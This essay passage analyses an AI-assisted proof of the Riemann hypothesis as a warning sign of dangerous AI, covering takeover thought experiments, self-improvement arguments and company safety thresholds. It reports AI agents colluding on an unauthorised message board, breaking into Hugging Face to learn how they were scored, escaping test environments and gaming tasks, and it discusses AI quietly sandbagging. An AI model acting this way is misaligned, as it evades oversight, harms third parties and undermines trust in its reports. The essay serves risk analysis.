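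A solved problem also sets a minimum for what a company can achieve with its best model, a large budget and expert help. This is useful to outsiders, who may be unable to test the model themselves. They should attribute the result to the model, budget and help together, not to the model alone. Failure to solve a problem does not establish an upper limit on what the company can achieve with the same resources.

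We can reasonably expect similar success on other tasks where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The same companies' models found the new 3-SAT algorithms within weeks of the Navier–Stokes proof, and designing a circuit to meet an exact specification is a similar kind of task. Proving a famous theorem is much weaker evidence of ability at work that only people can judge. Testing that work directly makes more sense, even with a test as rough as 92 pairs of research proposals.

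A benchmark run under fixed conditions works much better than a count of famous problems for comparing two models or tracking one company's progress from year to year. Anthropic's part in the Riemann proof doesn't show that its models are better than OpenAI's, whose October papers were the proof's starting point.

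## Are solved problems a warning of dangerous AI?

A solved problem can be a poor measure of an AI system and still be a useful warning, because a warning only has to come before the danger and get people to act. Yudkowsky's post about the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, treats the hypothesis as a warning that people had named "over the last three decades". The hypothesis does have a long history in writing about AI safety, but for most of that time writers used it as an example of a badly chosen goal, which has little to do with how capable an AI is.

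### The Riemann hypothesis as a goal

Accounts of AI becoming dangerous by trying to solve a famous problem usually begin with Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in the 2003 edition of their AI textbook that Minsky once suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* credits him only with "possibly" originating the idea.

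Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, included the scenario among the failures that people most often asked about. Someone asks an AI to solve the hypothesis. To get enough computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, which kills everyone, including the person who wanted the proof. Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen:

- The AI treats the proof as a step towards helping people, but doesn't look far enough ahead to notice that its plan would kill them.
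- The programmers make the proof the AI's ultimate goal. They leave out their own reasons for wanting it, and the fact that they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people.

He was not very worried about the first. He thought an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice the harm, and that smaller mistakes of the same kind would turn up in the laboratory beforehand. The second would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". He has since become much more pessimistic, as the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows.

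*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) puts the worry in general terms. Its "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. Its "instrumental convergence thesis" is that machines with very different final goals would still pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. The Riemann example in Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, combines the two theses, since the machine seizes resources to achieve a goal that sounds harmless.

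Any sufficiently demanding calculation could replace the Riemann hypothesis in Minsky's thought experiment. The program is dangerous partly because the problem is too hard for the computers it already has, and it takes over the Earth to get more. Alpöge and Claude needed 41 days and the computers Anthropic gave them, so the thought experiment, taken literally, makes the November proof slightly reassuring.

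*Superintelligence* discusses dangerous abilities in a separate chapter. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Mathematics is not on the list, though it could clearly help with self-improvement.

### Who named it in advance?

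Testing Yudkowsky's claim requires finding people who treated a proof as a sign of dangerous ability. Häggström cites Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later compiled the Lean proof. Sutherland said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". Häggström had remembered a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as another example, but found that Alexander had written about P versus NP. Alexander was also asking how far a much larger version of GPT-2, an early language model, could go, not where danger begins.

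Snider links to an earlier post in which Yudkowsky named the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. The post dates from 22 December 2024, according to the timestamp encoded in its ID.

These examples support a claim of about two years, not three decades. Yudkowsky may have been counting the thought experiment, which is at least 25 years old, or remembering conversations that nobody has cited. But the thought experiment is about what an AI would do to get a proof, and it would apply equally to an AI that never found one.

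The warning wasn't common knowledge among mathematicians either. At a Harvard workshop in October 2024, a group of them told a reporter for Scientific American that they didn't mind whether a person or a computer solved their favourite open problem. When the reporter asked whether that included the Riemann hypothesis, the mood cooled slightly and some of them smirked.

Two years is still long enough to matter, because no AI system was close to a proof when Sutherland and Yudkowsky spoke. Others thought the idea absurd at the time. In September 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the problem.

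### The argument from testable tasks

Yudkowsky's argument in November 2026 has nothing to do with converting the solar system. It goes roughly like this:

1. The methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".
2. Making AI better is a task of this kind.
3. So AI may soon become very good at improving AI, and each improved system could help to build the next.
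4. AI that improved this way could become a threat to human survival, perhaps with little notice.

Häggström makes a similar argument. He writes that mathematics has much in common with AI research, as do software engineering and cybersecurity, the two other fields in which AI has advanced most over the past year. He thinks the best systems will probably be able to start a cycle of self-improvement within months. Williams also finds the proof similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable, but adds that nobody knows for sure whether faster progress will follow.

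Yudkowsky can accept that an AI able to prove theorems may stay bad at tasks without a clear test, such as planning a wedding, as long as AI research isn't one of those tasks.

Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. A weapon typically needs about 90%, so the company could truthfully say that its uranium isn't deadly yet, but Yudkowsky is concerned about the production line that made it.

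The comparison is more alarming than it looks from the percentages alone. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 is mixed with about 140 kilograms of other uranium. At 15% enrichment it is mixed with less than 6 kilograms, and at 90% with about a tenth of a kilogram, so most of the other uranium is gone by 15%. By the standard formula for enrichment work, a plant whose waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 has done about nine-tenths of the work of reaching 90% by the time it reaches 15%.

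But physicists know how much work remains at each stage, and the same machines can do the rest. Nobody has a comparable formula for the distance between a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis and one that can rapidly improve itself. The right figure might be 15% or 2%. The comparison explains what Yudkowsky fears, but it isn't evidence that he is right.

Timothy Gowers was one of the mathematicians who reacted to the proof with alarm. Snider cites his post as an example of people taking the proof as a bad sign for AI safety. Gowers's concern was recent but predated the proof. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, an essay of 16 October, Gowers (2026) recalls a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, in which he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. By October he regarded his old arguments as the kind that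 make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes.

Gowers came to take the subject seriously partly because of his fellow Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, who announced immediately after receiving the medal in 2026 that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute. He was still too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk, but thought the stakes justified the work. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, that would save more than eight million lives on average.

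### Is AI research a testable task?

Some AI research is clearly easy to check. If an agent rewrites a program that trains models, people can time the new version to see whether it is faster. A new training method takes longer to test, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and training a large one can take months. Testing how well an agent chooses research questions is harder still, as the 92 pairs of research proposals in the TASTE benchmark showed.

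OpenAI published figures on this in *Research acceleration* on 18 November, two days before the Riemann announcement. In October, its agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

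The last figure fits poorly with Yudkowsky's first premise. Code for serving models is about as testable as anything in AI research, since researchers can check whether it produces the right output quickly enough. If a clear test were enough to make AI very good at a task, agents should have done well here. Yet they did far better at watching a training run for signs of trouble, which seems to require more judgement. The two kinds of task may differ in difficulty, and researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the figures can't show how much testability matters by itself, but they do show that something else matters too.

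The trend is more favourable to him, since the overall success rate doubled in seven months. And a 46% success rate is worth much more when failures are easy to detect. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row, all of which have to succeed. An agent that gets each one right 46% of the time would finish the project about once in 2,400 attempts. Now suppose that a reliable test follows each task and the agent can try up to five times. If the tries are independent, it completes each task with probability

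$$1 - 0.54^5 \approx 95\%$$

and the whole project about 62% of the time.

However, attempts are rarely independent. An agent that fails because it doesn't understand a problem will probably fail again, as GPT-6 Astra did in its repeated attempts at 56 of the Erdős conjectures. A more realistic figure would be between one in 2,400 and 62%. People can also help when an agent gets stuck, and AI companies have plenty of good researchers who could do this, so the fact that Claude had help from Alpöge shouldn't much reassure anyone worried about how fast a company could move.

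There is also direct evidence from Anthropic that AI can improve AI on a task with a clear test. In August, Chen and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deceiving or flattering users, in small models with public weights. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already identified the failures and built ways to measure them, which is often most of the work in research.

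### From improvement to rapid improvement

AI could be good at AI research and still speed it up only moderately. Suppose agents take over 70% of the work on a project and do it ten times as fast, while the remaining 30% takes as long as before, perhaps because people are waiting for a training run to finish. The project then takes 37% of its original time, so research goes about 2.7 times as fast. If the agents did their share instantly, research would still go only about 3.3 times as fast.

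Better algorithms could raise that limit by shortening the training runs. When someone suggested that the Riemann hypothesis had simply been easier than expected, Soares accepted that it might have been, but said that much more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier to find than expected too.

AI found surprising algorithms in October, which is good evidence that experts can be wrong about which algorithms exist. But the new methods for 3-SAT are faster only on puzzles too large for any computer to store, whereas a new way of training a model has to work on the hardware that companies own. The algorithms are therefore weak evidence that a large practical saving in computation is about to appear.

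An acceleration could cause trouble without being explosive. At 2.7 times the old speed, three years of progress would take a little over thirteen months, so people would have less time to test models, write laws and set up safeguards.

The fourth premise depends on whether people could still control the resulting systems. Events in 2026 give it some support. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated how OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the first anniversary of the book, describes groups of agents working together over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access.

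This was much closer to Minsky's thought experiment than anything reported about the Riemann proof. It is also the kind of smaller mistake that Yudkowsky, in 2001, expected to see in the laboratory first. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, four months before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and they attacked other people's computers, apparently mainly to learn how their work was being scored. No behaviour of that kind is known to have occurred during the work on the proof.

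Someone might reasonably doubt every step of Yudkowsky's argument and still think it important. If the probability of each step, given the ones before it, is only 30%, the probability of all four is $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%. By Gowers's arithmetic, that is more than 60 million expected deaths.

This is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how much more concerned the proof should make anyone. The proof is mainly evidence about the first premise. For the second and third, the success rate on real AI research tasks is better evidence than a theorem about prime numbers. OpenAI had published its figures for those tasks two days earlier, so anyone who had read them had less to learn from the proof.

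### Snider's reply

Three days after the announcement, Josh Snider argued that people were drawing the wrong conclusion about safety. Snider accepts that AI will probably make similar leaps in AI research soon, but thinks the proof should not raise anyone's estimate of the probability of disaster, for two reasons.

First, AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently in the wider world. Snider calls this a lucky coincidence, since companies were training for both. Second, Claude behaved well. Some safety researchers had predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behaviour does not. Snider writes that Claude instead became a superhuman mathematician that people can leave running unsupervised for weeks.

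Snider gives two examples of what could have gone wrong. Claude could have told Alpöge that the problem was too hard, or talked him into an easier one, and he probably would not have noticed. It could also have tried to hack into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution. Snider expects the security measures added after the Hugging Face attack would have caught this, and no such attempt made the news.

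If an AI can be both this capable and this well behaved, people might be able to use it for safety research. An AI that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also be able to work out what the billions of features inside a model do. Snider takes the proof as evidence that there is a period when AI can do this research and still be trusted with it. This would answer a standard objection, that an AI clever enough to do the research would be too dangerous to trust.

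A commenter called Random Developer replied that this depends on whether there is anything for such research to find. If making AI reliably safe is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is excellent news. But the commenter suspects that making AI safe is much harder, perhaps harder than proving that P differs from NP, and that lasting control of a superintelligence may be impossible. In that case, the same AI would be a superb research assistant for building more powerful AI, but safety research would get nowhere. The commenter thinks there is already more than enough reason to pause.

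Part of this disagreement is again about testing. People can test whether a new model is more capable by giving it harder tasks, but it is much harder to test whether it would behave well in a situation nobody has thought of, or when it can tell nobody is watching. If AI becomes very good at whatever people can test, it may therefore speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. The ten failures in Anthropic's August study are only a partial exception.

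The evidence for Claude's good behaviour is also weaker than it looks. Lean leaves little room for cheating, so honest work was nearly the only way to succeed. Safety research usually has no such checker, so an AI could more easily produce work that only looked convincing. When Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August, it produced a smaller result and did not pass it off as the full proof, which counts in its favour. But outsiders haven't seen the records of either attempt, and the lack of reported misconduct is only weak evidence that none occurred.

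Snider's claim about the order of events is the most doubtful part of the reply. Another commenter, jonathanbreitg, asked what "broad real-world autonomy" means and how it differs from research. Snider may be right if it means operating a robot, but if it includes breaking into other companies' computers without permission, AI agents were doing that in July. Yudkowsky and colleagues also write that by March, Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at a level previously associated with governments. Hacking is one of Bostrom's six superpowers, and by this account AI had it about eight months before the Riemann proof.

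### What a useful warning needs

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because carbon monoxide affects a small bird before it affects a person. The canary was useful because everyone knew the sign beforehand, had agreed to leave if they saw it, and could see it while there was still time to get out.

The Riemann hypothesis meets the first of these conditions only loosely. The mathematical statement is exact, but nobody had defined what it would mean for AI to prove it. Sutherland spoke of "an AI that can prove" it, but Alpöge supplied the early ideas for the November proof and chose its direction, so one could argue that the threshold has not been crossed. A usable threshold would have specified how much human help and computing power were allowed, as the Erdős benchmark does.

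A proof of the hypothesis would have been little use as a warning because people had not agreed beforehand how to respond to one. Yudkowsky wanted AI development to stop with or without a proof, and people who did not want it to stop had never promised to change their minds if the hypothesis was proved.

The public learned of the proof quickly, four days after Alpöge and Claude had it, and independent experts verified it a day later. By contrast, OpenAI's agents began breaking out of their test environments in May, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues. The company disclosed this only at the end of July, and the public did not learn how serious it had been until August.

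Outsiders can also check a proof for themselves. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, gives this as the reason mathematicians should speak up. They "can see independently, and very clearly" how fast AI is improving, while many people suspect that talk of danger is hype from AI companies. Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president on 16 September, eight days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with AI companies.

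So solved problems had already helped to raise the alarm two months before the Riemann proof. But mathematicians can see for themselves only how fast AI is progressing in mathematics. To judge whether the systems are dangerous, they rely on the same reports as everyone else. Solved problems also have a serious weakness as a warning sign, because the public learns of them only if the company announces them. Anthropic didn't have to announce the proof, and a company that feared the reaction could have kept it secret.

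### What the companies had agreed to watch for

The leading AI companies do have written thresholds. Each publishes a safety framework, which names abilities that would call for stronger precautions. The frameworks in force in 2025, before any of the Millennium results, named no mathematical theorem. All three covered help with biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. They also covered AI research, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's argument:

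- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company who works remotely. A higher threshold was for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a "High" level for a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" meant fully automated AI research, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.
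- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a level for AI that could replace any team at Google working on improving AI, at a similar cost.

These thresholds came with planned responses. OpenAI, for example, committed to halting further development at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The companies wrote these commitments, can revise them, and do most of the measuring themselves. Even so, a threshold for AI research is a more sensible trigger than a theorem, because it concerns the ability that people are worried about. A company's models could also reach it without solving a famous problem.

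Mathematics could still provide an early, public check. A company could promise to run its full set of AI research tests and publish the results whenever one of its models solved a certain share of a fixed list of open problems within a fixed budget. Outsiders could then check part of the evidence.

No such arrangement existed in November, so the proof triggered no automatic response. Mostly, argument followed, including the debate over perplexity. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. On 30 November, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. On 4 December, Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on the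 problem.

The attack on Hugging Face had more concrete consequences. It led to METR's investigation and tighter security, and the Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI over it on 16 November, the day Alpöge and Claude finished their proof.
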